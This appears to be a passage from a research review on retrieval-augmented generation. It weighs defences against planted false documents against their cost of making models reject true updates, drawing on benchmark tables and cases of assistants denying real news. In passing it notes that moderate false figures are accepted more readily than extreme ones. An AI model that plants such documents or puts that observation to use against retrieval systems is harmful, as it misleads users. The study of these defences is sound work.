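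The prior is still likely to be poor, for two reasons. Models often have little knowledge of the last months before their cutoff, as GPT-4 Turbo's results on RealTimeQA showed. The questions also come from weekly quizzes, and the standard prompt has no place for a date. A model asked which national leader announced his resignation "this week" may have learned about Boris Johnson's resignation and still write a note about someone who resigned in another week. The note would then be accurate but about the wrong week, and adding the quiz date to the prompt might fix that.

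The 17 and 21 points thus roughly measure the loss a prior-consistency check causes on legitimate updates, though they could be too high or too low. The loss might be smaller on a true post-cutoff event, because when the model writes "I don't know", Astute RAG has only the passages to work from. It might well be larger when a fact has changed and the model learned the old version from years of consistent text.

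### TrustRAG looks free on questions the model already knows

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG mainly on Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, none of which is about recent news. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent. The "note" is what the model first writes from memory.

| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without documents | 70 | 38 | 75 |
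| Documents, no defence | 71 | 71 | 79 |
| TrustRAG | 82 | 74 | 85 |
| TrustRAG without the note | 64 | 67 | 75 |
| TrustRAG, five planted documents per question | 83 | 67 | 87 |

In the first three rows, TrustRAG raises clean accuracy by 3 to 11 points. But on Natural Questions, the documents added only one point to what the model could answer alone, so a defence that threw away every true document would have scored almost as well as the undefended system.

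The fourth row is more informative about news. Without the note, TrustRAG scored 4 to 7 points below the undefended system on all three sets. The gain in clean accuracy therefore came from the model's memory, which hid the fact that the rest of the procedure modestly lowered accuracy. For a post-cutoff event the note should read "I don't know", so 4 to 7 points is probably the best available guess at how much accuracy TrustRAG loses on such questions. It's only a guess, because the model could still draw on its memory when it wrote the final answer. No row approximates a changed fact, for which the note is wrong instead of missing.

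The defence looks most impressive in the last row, but some of Llama's correct answers there may have come from true documents rather than from memory. Llama answered 83% of Natural Questions correctly with the defence, compared with 2% without one. Zhou and colleagues planted five documents per question and retrieved five, so if the planted documents had filled every place, nearly all those correct answers would have come from memory. But in a run with another model, Mistral Nemo, planted documents made up only 48% of those retrieved for Natural Questions and 36% for MS MARCO.

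HotpotQA is a cleaner case, because 98.6% of the retrieved documents were planted. Llama still scored 67%, which is oddly high given that it scored 38% from memory alone. TrustRAG's prompts may draw out more of what the model knows than a plain question does. Some HotpotQA questions also have only two possible answers, so a model that recognises the planted answer as false can work out the right one.

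Neither source of correct answers would help much with the news. In Lai and Huang's tests, models without documents correctly answered at most 10% of questions about post-cutoff events. If planted documents fill the search results for such a question, a defence can do no better than refuse to answer, but a benchmark of old questions rewards a confident answer from memory instead.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of this, asking how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. The first stage correctly removed two planted documents that gave the number as five, and left three about a comedy sketch and pepper spray. The model's note gave the number as four. At the second prompt, the model dismissed all three remaining documents as irrelevant and copied its note into the merged text. At the third, it treated that text as external information and took its being "consistent with my own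 knowledge" as a sign that it was reliable.

The answer was right, and it will stay right because the series ended in 2007. For a series that is still running, the same steps would give the number of seasons as of the model's cutoff and present the model's own note to it as confirmation. This kind of false agreement seemed possible in the PayPal example, and here it occurred in an actual run.

Another of their examples is about where the San Jose Sharks play ice hockey. A planted document named Levi's Stadium, and the model excluded it "as it is not the correct home stadium". A true document and the model's note both named the SAP Center, so the decision was sound. But if the team had moved after the cutoff, the model would have raised the same objection to the first report of the move.

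One of Zhou and colleagues' results suggests that TrustRAG can help when the model's memory is of little use. RAMDocs is a set of questions about ambiguous names, and its documents include false and irrelevant ones. A model scored 5.8% on it without documents, probably in part because many of the questions have several right answers. With documents, accuracy was 32.6% without a defence, 31.8% with Astute RAG and 39.6% with TrustRAG, using Llama 3.3 70B for both defences. So TrustRAG does more than fall back on memory. Its instructions to drop irrelevant text and group what agrees may also help with news, although RAMDocs has no category for outdated answers.

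### Newer defences

No defence from 2026 seems to have a published score on FreshQA or another set of dated questions. Jiao and colleagues say only that they tested GuardRAG with public question-answering benchmarks and established attacks, which is the usual practice.

Kumar and colleagues state the limits of their filter more fully. They exclude attacks on questions with several valid answers, because how stable the answer is reveals little in those cases. A similar difficulty arises for a while after a fact changes, because legitimate pages give two different answers.

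## What happens when a model is told to trust its own knowledge first?

TrustRAG and similar defences need several prompts, but an operator can add a crude prior-consistency check with one instruction telling the model to trust its own knowledge when a passage contradicts it. Lai and Huang tested this in FutureBench. On events from before the models' cutoffs, the instruction made all five models repeat fewer planted answers and hardly affected how well they used true passages. For newer events, they tested the instruction only with o4-mini, and it prevented a few false answers but also some true ones. They didn't test it on facts that had changed, where it is likely to do the most harm.

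### How FutureBench works

FutureBench has 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 cover January 2020 to April 2024 and 1,802 cover November 2024 to April 2026. The six models' cutoffs fall between June and October 2024, in the gap between the two groups.

Each model first answers the questions without a passage, which shows which answers it knows. It then answers again with a passage. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages for each question, all in a news style and of similar length. One supports the true answer, one supports a planted false answer, and one contains neither. None names a source. Every prompt uses the same passages, so differences in results between prompts can't come from the passages.

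The main prompts differ in which source wins a conflict:

- **Baseline**, the prompt behind the FutureBench figures given earlier, has the model settle a conflict by giving the answer it believes is correct.
- **Adversarial-Aware** warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and puts the model's knowledge first. It adds that a passage that contradicts this knowledge is "likely wrong".
- **Soft** tells the model to weigh the passage against its knowledge and to prefer its knowledge if the passage seems incorrect.
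- **Passage-first** tells the model to prefer the passage.
- **Verify** tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and to decline if it isn't. The passage remains the main basis for the answer, though the model may use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

The Baseline prompt already leans towards the model's prior knowledge, so comparing it with the Adversarial-Aware prompt shows the effect of a firmer instruction, not the full effect of adding a check. Gemini also graded the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample of 200 grades, but no person reviewed the grades.

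### Events from before the cutoff

The table gives false-answer adoption in percent. It separates the questions each model answered correctly in the probe from those it didn't.

| Model | Known, Baseline | Known, Adversarial-Aware | Unknown, Baseline | Unknown, Adversarial-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 29.8 | 91.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 47.8 | 92.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 | 53.5 | 94.0 | 84.5 |
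| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 12.9 | 76.4 | 54.1 |
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 13.8 | 53.8 | 44.0 |

Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point in every model, so for old events the instruction seems to reduce planted answers with little downside. Even with the instruction, though, GPT-4.1 mini repeated the planted answer on more than half of the questions it had just answered correctly without a passage.

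Surprisingly, GPT-5.1 also repeated about 90 fewer planted answers on its 403 unknown questions, where it had no correct answer of its own. If it had also rejected about 90 more true passages on those questions, its overall accuracy with true passages would have dropped by about five points. That drop didn't occur, so the model probably recognised some true answers that it couldn't produce unaided. Such recognition would make the model less likely to accept a legitimate update, because the old name is the familiar one.

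### Events the models never learned about

Lai and Huang tested the Adversarial-Aware instruction on 902 questions about post-cutoff events, dated December 2025 to April 2026. With it, o4-mini's adoption of false answers fell from 82.3% to 75.2%, but its accuracy with true passages also fell by 2.5 points. Over 902 questions, that is about 64 fewer false answers when the passages are false and 23 fewer correct answers when they are true. If losing a correct answer is as bad as adopting a false one, the instruction helps overall only when more than about a quarter of passages are false.

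The small effect makes sense, since o4-mini had prior knowledge of the answers to only a tenth of the post-cutoff questions. The prompt instructs a model with no prior knowledge of the topic to use the passage "cautiously", and in practice the model mostly just uses it. The rule therefore rarely stops the model from accepting a report, whether true or false.

Even the seven-point drop may be specific to o4-mini. The other models were not tested with Adversarial-Aware on these questions, but four of them were tested with Soft, which also favours the model's own knowledge. The table shows false-answer adoption, in percent, on the same 902 questions.

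| Model | Baseline | Soft | Passage-first | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7 | 92.0 | 96.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 92.8 |
| o4-mini | 82.3 | 69.0 | 97.3 | 95.6 |

The Soft prompt lowered o4-mini's rate by 13 points and moved the other models' rates by about one point in either direction. It looks like the best prompt for o4-mini, but nobody measured its effect on true passages, so the rate may have dropped because o4-mini became more likely to reject any passage, true or false.

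Another prompt, Knowledge-Anchor, follows the order of steps in Astute RAG and TrustRAG more closely. The model is told to settle on its own answer first, then read the passage and keep its answer if the two conflict. This had almost no effect on o4-mini. Adoption was 84.1%, slightly above Baseline, and true-passage accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 1.1 points. Unlike in TrustRAG, though, the model never writes down its first answer, because the prompt asks only for a final one.

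All these questions concern new events, not replaced values such as the name of PayPal's chief executive. A model that learned that Alex Chriss runs PayPal has prior knowledge, so Adversarial-Aware's advice to use the passage cautiously doesn't apply. Instead, the prompt instructs it to treat a page naming Enrique Lores as likely wrong. If the model follows that instruction, it gives the stale answer. GPT-5.1 had the lowest adoption on known questions under this prompt, at 12.9%, so it might reject most updates too.

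The models are also no longer current. The newest of the six, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025. A newer model might accept the page despite the instruction, reasoning that a chief executive can change, but FutureBench doesn't show whether any would.

### Checking a passage while putting it first

The Verify prompt did badly on old events, although it sounds safer than a rule that simply favours one side. False-answer adoption rose in all five models, from 33.9% to 87.0% in o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% in GPT-5.1. True-passage accuracy also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5% in GPT-5.1. Both changes could affect the same question. When asked which caucus Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini gave the right answer with either passage under Baseline. Under Verify, it repeated the planted answer when given the false passage and declined to answer when given the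 true one.

The models had retained the knowledge. On 552 questions, GPT-5.1 gave the correct answer under Baseline but repeated the planted answer under Verify. Under Adversarial-Aware, it gave the correct answer again on 546 of them.

On questions about events after the cutoff, Verify made some models more reluctant to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted false answers less often, down from 71.6% to 60.9%, but its accuracy with true passages fell further, from 71.6% to 56.0%. Of the 247 responses that stopped repeating a planted answer, 243 became refusals and four became correct. Another 290 responses that had been correct with true passages also became refusals. For someone asking about the news, this is a poor tradeoff unless false pages are common. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell by 8.9 points, with no significant drop in how often it adopted false answers.

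These losses may be somewhat overstated. Under Verify, all six models accepted false passages about post-cutoff events more often than true ones. DeepSeek-V3, for example, repeated 89.0% of the planted answers but gave only 63.4% of the true ones. It had almost no knowledge of these events, so its beliefs can hardly explain the gap. The true and false passages probably differ. Gemini wrote most of the false ones to assert a plausible answer, while the automatic test for true ones required only that the answer appear somewhere in the text. Some refusals may therefore have been reasonable.

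The comparison with Passage-first helps separate the effect of the check from the effect of ranking sources. On the 902 newest questions, all five models tested had higher adoption under Passage-first than under Baseline, and lower adoption under Verify than under Passage-first. So checking reduced adoption, but in o4-mini it did so by 1.8 points, after the passage-first rule had added 15.1.

o4-mini's explanations suggest that the check often never reached the conflict. One question asks when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. The model knew the date, 14 October 2025, presumably because Microsoft had announced it in advance, but under Verify it gave the planted date in 2028. Lai and Huang took 31 post-cutoff cases like this and asked the model to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It still gave the false answer in 27 cases, and its responses did not mention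 its earlier answer or point out the conflict.

### When models overruled documents in 2024

*ClashEval* had already measured how models choose between a document and their memory, using 1,294 questions of six kinds. With each question, the researchers gave the model one document, either unchanged or with the answer altered. The table shows percentage accuracy without a document and with the correct one.

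| Kind of question | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with document | Claude Opus alone | Claude Opus with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 8.8 | 97.1 | 10.9 | 96.6 |
| Names | 44.5 | 99.0 | 40.0 | 99.5 |
| Years | 54.0 | 99.0 | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| Locations | 57.5 | 92.5 | 55.0 | 93.5 |
| Drug doses | 57.8 | 86.3 | 56.6 | 82.7 |
| Olympic records | 62.8 | 92.1 | 71.7 | 95.3 |

The news questions came from Associated Press stories of March 2024 and asked for numbers, such as the points a basketball player scored. Neither model knew many of the answers, and both accepted nearly all the true ones. This fits the FutureBench results for new events. Resistance was highest on the drug questions, although some of those errors may come from misreading dosage pages. The records are less reliable, because at least one reference value is impossible, a time of 49.45 seconds for a 10,000-metre speed skating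 race.

Within each kind of question, the more probable a model's own answer was, the less often it followed the document. At the steepest slope reported, each 10-point rise in the probability of the model's answer was associated with a 4.5-point drop in its chance of following the document. On that slope, a model that gives an outdated name a 95% probability would follow a correcting document about 22 points less often than one that gives it 45%. The relationship was weaker for news than for dates.

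The size of the discrepancy mattered too. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It accepted a page that gave 30 and an altered page that gave 45, but kept its own answer when the page gave 3, 12 or 300. An attacker would therefore do better with a false figure like 45 than with a more extreme one. The model might also reject an honest page that reports a sudden large change, such as a collapse in a share price.

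GPT-4 followed documents less under a "loose" prompt, which invited it to use its judgement, than under a "strict" one, which forbade it to use previous knowledge. The loose prompt also gave the model's confidence more influence, which is a problem if the model is confident in outdated knowledge.

*ClashEval* includes a prior-consistency check that compares the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the document, and returns the answer from memory if its probability is higher. Answers based on documents nearly always get high probabilities, so a better version compares percentiles instead. That version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

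The cost in true documents was also large. Where only the model was right, GPT-4o had followed the wrong document in about 61% of cases, and the check cut this to 21%. Where only the document was right, the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its wrong belief rose from 4% to 17%. For GPT-3.5 it rose from 6% to 29%, and for Llama 3 from 4% to 38%. (The published rates are half these figures, because they count both situations together and the two appear to be equally common.)

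These are direct measurements of a check rejecting true documents, though the questions weren't chosen because their answers had changed. For GPT-4o, the check prevented about 39 errors per 100 wrong documents and added about 13 per 100 right ones, so it reduces total errors when more than about a quarter of the contradicting documents are wrong. In the earlier example of chief executives, with a 10% chance of change and 1% of documents planted, 9% of the contradicting documents were wrong. The check would do more harm than good there, even before accounting for the model's greater confidence in a name that appears in years of training data.

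Adding four similar documents to the correct one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on news from 97.1% to 92.4% and Claude Opus's from 96.6% to 85.3%. Real searches usually return several pages, so results from tests with a single passage probably overstate accuracy in practice.

### Corrections to beliefs the model already holds

Without a defence, models usually accept a correction. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave small open models real passages containing the right answers to questions the models had answered wrongly. The models kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and question set. They gave the right answer in roughly three quarters of cases, and most of their errors were new wrong answers.

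But the models were more likely to keep the old answer if it also appeared in the passage. This is a problem for legitimate updates, because a report about a new chief executive will usually name the previous one. Most of the mistaken beliefs in that study were also probably just bad guesses, which a model is likely to give up more easily than a name that was right for years.

*KARLA* (2026) gives a better idea of what happens when a model's beliefs are strong. It alters some facts in a database, then compares its own method with a system that puts facts from that database into the prompt. That system answered 89.1% of questions correctly for the least popular subjects and 77.8% for the most popular, so the error rate about doubled for the subjects the model had presumably read most about. Sometimes the model repeated the old value, and sometimes it gave a value that matched neither the old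 nor the new. Altered facts aren't real updates, but this supports the earlier suggestion that models are least likely to accept updates to the best-known facts.

Another possibility is that models give up beliefs about changeable facts more easily. Two studies reached opposite conclusions on this, and Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reran both in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*. The first found changing facts harder to update, but it identified them by counting Wikipedia edits, so many had never really changed. The second used facts that do change, such as who holds a post, and found them easier to update than fixed ones. That result held up when Dey and colleagues applied both studies' measures to the second study's questions.

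This is mildly encouraging, but some of the easier updates came from prompts that began "Imagine that" and then gave a false value. Such prompts invite the model to set its beliefs aside, whereas a knowledge-first prompt tells it to rely on them.

The best recent test, *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), uses Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts. *ViAdminShift* tested 67 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1, and at least 20 knew about the reform. Yet 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

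A model's first answer is therefore a poor guide to what it knows. If the prompt asks for that answer and then gives it priority, the model may reject a correct page that it could have confirmed from its own training. Some of the old answers are defensible, because a question that names an abolished district can be read as asking about the old map. The problem seems smaller for officeholders. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, four open models preferred the previous officeholder in 4% to 10% of the handovers where they could name the new one.

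Phan and Nguyen also gave 12 models an old passage and a new one together. Seven small models that didn't know about the reform gave the outdated answer to 14% to 30% of the questions, while the five that knew about it did so for 0% to 5%. Those five also differed in size or provider, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Most of the new passages were clean, dated sentences generated from official tables, and real web pages would probably be harder to use. None of the models was told to trust its own knowledge first, so these are the rates of stale answers before an operator adds a rule that favours the old belief.

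Where the date appears also matters. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the questions. With reasoning on and "as of" the date written into the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. An operator who adds a date to a defence's prompts should therefore probably put it in the question.

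## Do models with web search keep old answers when the new one has been found?

Models with web search sometimes keep an old answer after finding the new one, but less often than the experiments on fact-checking judges might suggest. Walters and colleagues tested models with web search on facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs, and about 4% of the answers gave the old value. More than three quarters of these stale answers came from runs in which the model never opened a web page. The models ran without a poisoning defence, so the study measures only their existing tendency to give old answers, which a prior-consistency check would increase.

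### A test on 225 changed facts

All the facts changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff reported for any of the models. They cover drug labels (62 facts), finance (52), sport (47), people (43), company filings (13) and chemicals (8). Typical changes include a footballer's transfer, a death or a new clause in a drug's safety information. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 24 of 103 open questions right, so a model can infer or guess some of the new values.

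Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, first answered using OpenAI's live search. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten saved search results for each fact. Each result had a title, an address and a snippet (the few lines of text a search engine shows under a link), and the models could open the pages. For 62 of the 223 facts in this part of the study, the page with the current answer wasn't in the top ten, so the researchers inserted it. Every prompt stated the date.

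| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Runs in which the model opened no page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, live search | 93.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8% | 76.0% |

With the saved results, accuracy on open questions ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%, so undefended models usually give the new value. But these scores exclude questions that a model declined to answer. Qwen's score is based on 155 answers and GLM's on 213. A model that found the new page, treated it as unreliable and declined to answer would not score lower, so a test of a prior-consistency check that uses these questions also needs to count refusals.

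### Answering from the snippets

Across all question types, models gave a stale answer in 6.4% of runs in which they opened no page, 1.7% of runs in which they opened a page without citing it, and 1.3% of runs in which they cited a page they had opened. The gap was widest in sport, where the open-weight models gave the old club in 20.2% of snippet-only runs and 2.1% of runs that cited an opened page, though the second figure is one stale answer in 48 runs.

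The snippets help explain the sports figures. For 72% of the sports facts, at least one snippet gave the player's new club, and for 70% at least one gave the old club. A model that reads only the snippets will therefore often see both names and have to choose, and a prior-consistency check would push it towards the old club. For drug labels, however, the snippets contained the new wording for only 8% of the facts and never contained the old wording.

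It's less clear that opening more pages would fix the problem. gpt-oss-120b opened a page in nearly every run and scored 92.4% on open questions, while Gemma opened one in about a third of its runs and scored 92.0%. Luna opened far fewer pages with live search than with the saved results yet scored slightly higher, perhaps because the live search returned 23 results at a time instead of ten. Qwen opened the fewest pages and did worst, but it is also the smallest model tested, which could explain both why it opened so few pages and why it did worst.

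The earlier PayPal example comes from Luna's live run. The prompt gave the date, 8 August 2026, and asked whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's own website, for Chriss's name together with "CEO" and "leadership". It got 18 results and opened none. It then said that Chriss was president and chief executive, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had held the job for five months.

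The log contains no evidence that Luna saw Lores's name and rejected it. The question contained the old name, Luna copied it into the search, and a search for "Alex Chriss CEO" is likely to favour old pages. The model's prior may have contributed, since a model that already favours Chriss as the answer is less likely to search further. But, as with the "Andrew Cuomo" answer in RealTimeQA, the problem seems to have started with the search.

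Questions that contain an old value seem to be harder for some models. With search, Gemma judged 77.2% of claims correctly, but it answered 92.0% of open questions correctly. Ordinary users may also see more stale answers than the study found, because most of its prompts required a final verdict, with "cannot verify" as an option. In a test without search, this requirement lowered Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

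When an open question included a request for sources, 27 of the 33 citations for stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with only six of the 694 citations for current answers. A user who clicked on the link in a stale answer would usually have discovered the mistake, but the model may have received only the page's snippet.

### Fetching the new page and using the old one

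Even a search service that fetches the new page may not pass it to the model. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested this by changing pages on the researchers' own server between questions. In follow-up questions after a change, OpenAI's service quoted the old version about 60% of the time, although it had fetched the new version while handling the same question.

The outdated answers seem to come from caching. A cache can respond immediately with its stored copy of a page and fetch a fresh copy for next time, so the first question after a change gets the old text. The outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens than the updated ones, which is consistent with the model never having received the new text. The server's log showed one fetch about three seconds after the question for both kinds of answer, so an operator who saw only the log might conclude that the model had received the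 correction and still gave the old answer.

### Putting the page in the prompt

In a smaller test, Walters and colleagues asked three models about 50 footballers and basketball players who changed clubs in 2026. They gave the models either no documents, a list of search results, or the player's current Wikipedia page, and asked whether a statement that named the old club was accurate. The table shows how often each model endorsed the outdated statement. The totals vary because models sometimes returned an empty reply.

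| Model | No documents | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma's results are the easiest to interpret. Without documents it endorsed half of the old clubs, so some of its beliefs were outdated, but it accepted the correction every time it was given the page. With search results it endorsed 14 old clubs, and it had opened no page in any of those 14 runs. This is good evidence that its stale answers with search came from not reading the pages.

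Qwen's results suggest a different cause. It endorsed only one old club without documents but 16 with search results, so searching made it much more likely to give an outdated answer. It may have already learned the old clubs and declined to endorse them without documents, but the simpler explanation is that it picked them up from the search results. It endorsed eight old clubs even when given the correct Wikipedia page. A player's page also lists former clubs, and a small model may confuse them with the current one. If the old clubs came from the documents, a check based on Qwen's prior would not address the cause, although it could still make the answers worse.

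These results are fairly reassuring for ordinary RAG systems, which don't rely on the model to open pages. But such systems often supply only fragments of pages, as Astute RAG does, so the model is in much the same position as one that reads only the list of search results.

The order of the text may also matter, because a model that searches reads the question before the pages. Walters and colleagues reran the 157 runs in which models had failed to find the outdated line in a short fact sheet, this time repeating the full prompt after each opened page. The models succeeded in 41 of these reruns (26%), though some might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Gemma without reasoning recovered in one of 22 cases, probably because it rarely opens a page.

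### The old and new answers inside the model

Some models still give the old answer when the prompt includes the correct page. To find out why, Walters and colleagues examined the internal activity of the same three models while the models answered questions about football transfers. For each player, they wrote two prompts. Both began with the date and a fact sheet headed, for example, "Here is what you know about Anthony Gordon". The first line of the fact sheet gave his old club, Newcastle United, as his current one. One prompt also included his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona. Both then asked which club he plays for.

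A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and only the last layer produces the next token. A technique called the logit lens takes the model's internal state at an earlier layer and converts it into token scores, as if that layer were the last. This gives each club a score at every layer. The effect of the page on a club is then

change = score with the page − score without the page

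The table shows the average change over the upper third of the layers, separately for runs in which the model switched to the new club and runs in which it repeated the old one. The scale of the scores differs between models, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Model | New club, model switched | New club, model kept old | Old club, model switched | Old club, model kept old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
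| Gemma 4 31B | +19.0 | +5.7 | −21.2 | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.3 | +0.9 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | +9.5 | +3.4 | −7.4 | −2.4 |

The page raised the new club's score even when the model gave the old answer, so the model had not simply ignored the page. But the old club's score did not fall enough. In Gemma, it hardly moved. In the other two models, the page had roughly a third of its usual effect on both clubs' scores, so weak suppression of the old club only partly explains their old answers. A second technique, the Jacobian lens, shows the lack of suppression more clearly in all three models.

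The higher-ranked club can also change between layers. When Qwen failed, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it near the end. gpt-oss-20b showed the same crossover, while in Gemma the old club rose first and stayed ahead. Models can also answer the same prompt differently. Given Gordon's page, Qwen answered Barcelona, while gpt-oss-20b kept the old answer, Newcastle.

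This analysis doesn't establish what caused the failures, because the researchers didn't alter the internal activity to see whether the answer changed. It also covers only sports transfers, and Gemma failed in just nine runs.

The prompts pair a fact sheet that tells the model what it "knows" with a page that contradicts it. This is close to TrustRAG's third prompt, which puts the model's own note beside the retrieved information. In the runs analysed, gpt-oss-20b repeated the old club 34 times out of 57, Qwen 13 out of 53 and Gemma 9 out of 71. In the earlier test, where the old club was only a claim to check, gpt-oss-20b endorsed it once in 50 with the page in the prompt. Presenting an outdated value as the model's own knowledge could make the model much more likely to repeat it, though the tasks differ in other ways and the runs may not be a representative sample.

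### Assistants that called true news false

Assistants have denied real events in well-documented cases, but in the most striking ones search was off or probably off. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and couldn't convince it that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model suggested he was trying to mislead it. The model had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date and apologised once it could look up current information.

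A more serious case followed the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, Wired magazine asked several assistants about it, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Perplexity suggested that any such reports probably came from misinformation. Two days later, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) concludes that ChatGPT had failed to search the first time. That is likely, but companies don't disclose how their assistants decide when to search, and two more days of coverage may have helped ChatGPT answer correctly.

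It is unclear whether Perplexity had searched the web. Its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that the question therefore received fewer computing resources. This safeguard may have contributed to the wrong answer, although it was applied to the question rather than to any retrieved documents.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran with other public broadcasters, includes answers that named outdated officeholders. Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in May and June 2025. All four could search the web, but the study has no record of which answers used a search. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers to the main questions. They often found outdated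 information but published no separate figure for it.

ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis when asked in late May who the pope was, more than a month after his death. ChatGPT cited web pages, so it had presumably searched, and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) notes that the cited source reported Leo XIV's election. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer that called him the current pope, so its error was evidently a failure to infer that he was no longer pope, rather than a rejection of the news. Gemini linked to no source, so it may not have searched.

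The same uncertainty applies to ChatGPT's answers that Olaf Scholz was German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg head of NATO. Friedrich Merz had replaced Scholz a month earlier, according to the German broadcaster DW. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception, also without citing a source, and suggested that it came from science fiction films or misinformation. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

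*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) provides the best evidence of a model treating its own search results as suspect. In February 2026, with search on, the blogger asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model's visible reasoning described the news it had retrieved as suggesting "alternate reality or satire", partly because the articles dated from 2026. It then gave the right answer, Pete Hegseth. On another question, the model treated the current date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it with an invented scenario. Stating the date may therefore help less than hoped when a model treats the date as suspect too.

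These are one user's examples, and jefftk found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end by treating the news as hypothetical and answering as if it were true. But Gemini had no instruction to act on its doubts. A prompt that puts the model's own knowledge first, or that warns only about the retrieved text, would give it a reason to act on them.

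## When is the model right and the document out of date?

A document that contradicts the model may be a legitimate update, deliberately false, or accurate when written but now out of date. If the model was trained on newer text than the document, its prior holds the current value, and a prior-consistency check is right to reject the document.

### How old are retrieved pages?

Outdated pages cause far more conflicts in ordinary search results than false ones do. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), annotators read Google's top results for 458 questions. They found 62 questions where the results disagreed because some pages were outdated, and only five where a page was probably false or misleading. The questions came from collections that tend to produce conflicts, so these counts are a poor guide to how common conflict is in general.

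But a page can be older than other pages and still be newer than the model. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that the pages Chinese AI search engines cite had a median age of 18 days for the most time-sensitive questions and 101 days for the least. The newest models in December 2026 have a June cutoff, so the typical cited page is newer than anything they trained on. Stored copies make little difference to this. For about 90 frequently updated homepages, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found that only 7% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than a week old.

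The check is therefore easier to justify for a company's own files or a fixed copy of Wikipedia than for live web search. Old documents can stay in such collections for years, while the operator replaces the model every few months.

### How often an old document overturns a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured what happens when a model knows the current answer and then reads an outdated document. The researchers collected 317 reversals, in which new guidance or a new rule replaced an old one: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one reversal, new guidance replaced the once-standard advice to take vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures.

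Each model answered without documents, then again with one line that gave the old recommendation and its year. An answer counted as poisoned only if the model was right the first time but not the second. In the main test, the prompt called the old line the "most current" documentation and told the model to follow it over its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that were poisoned.

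| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
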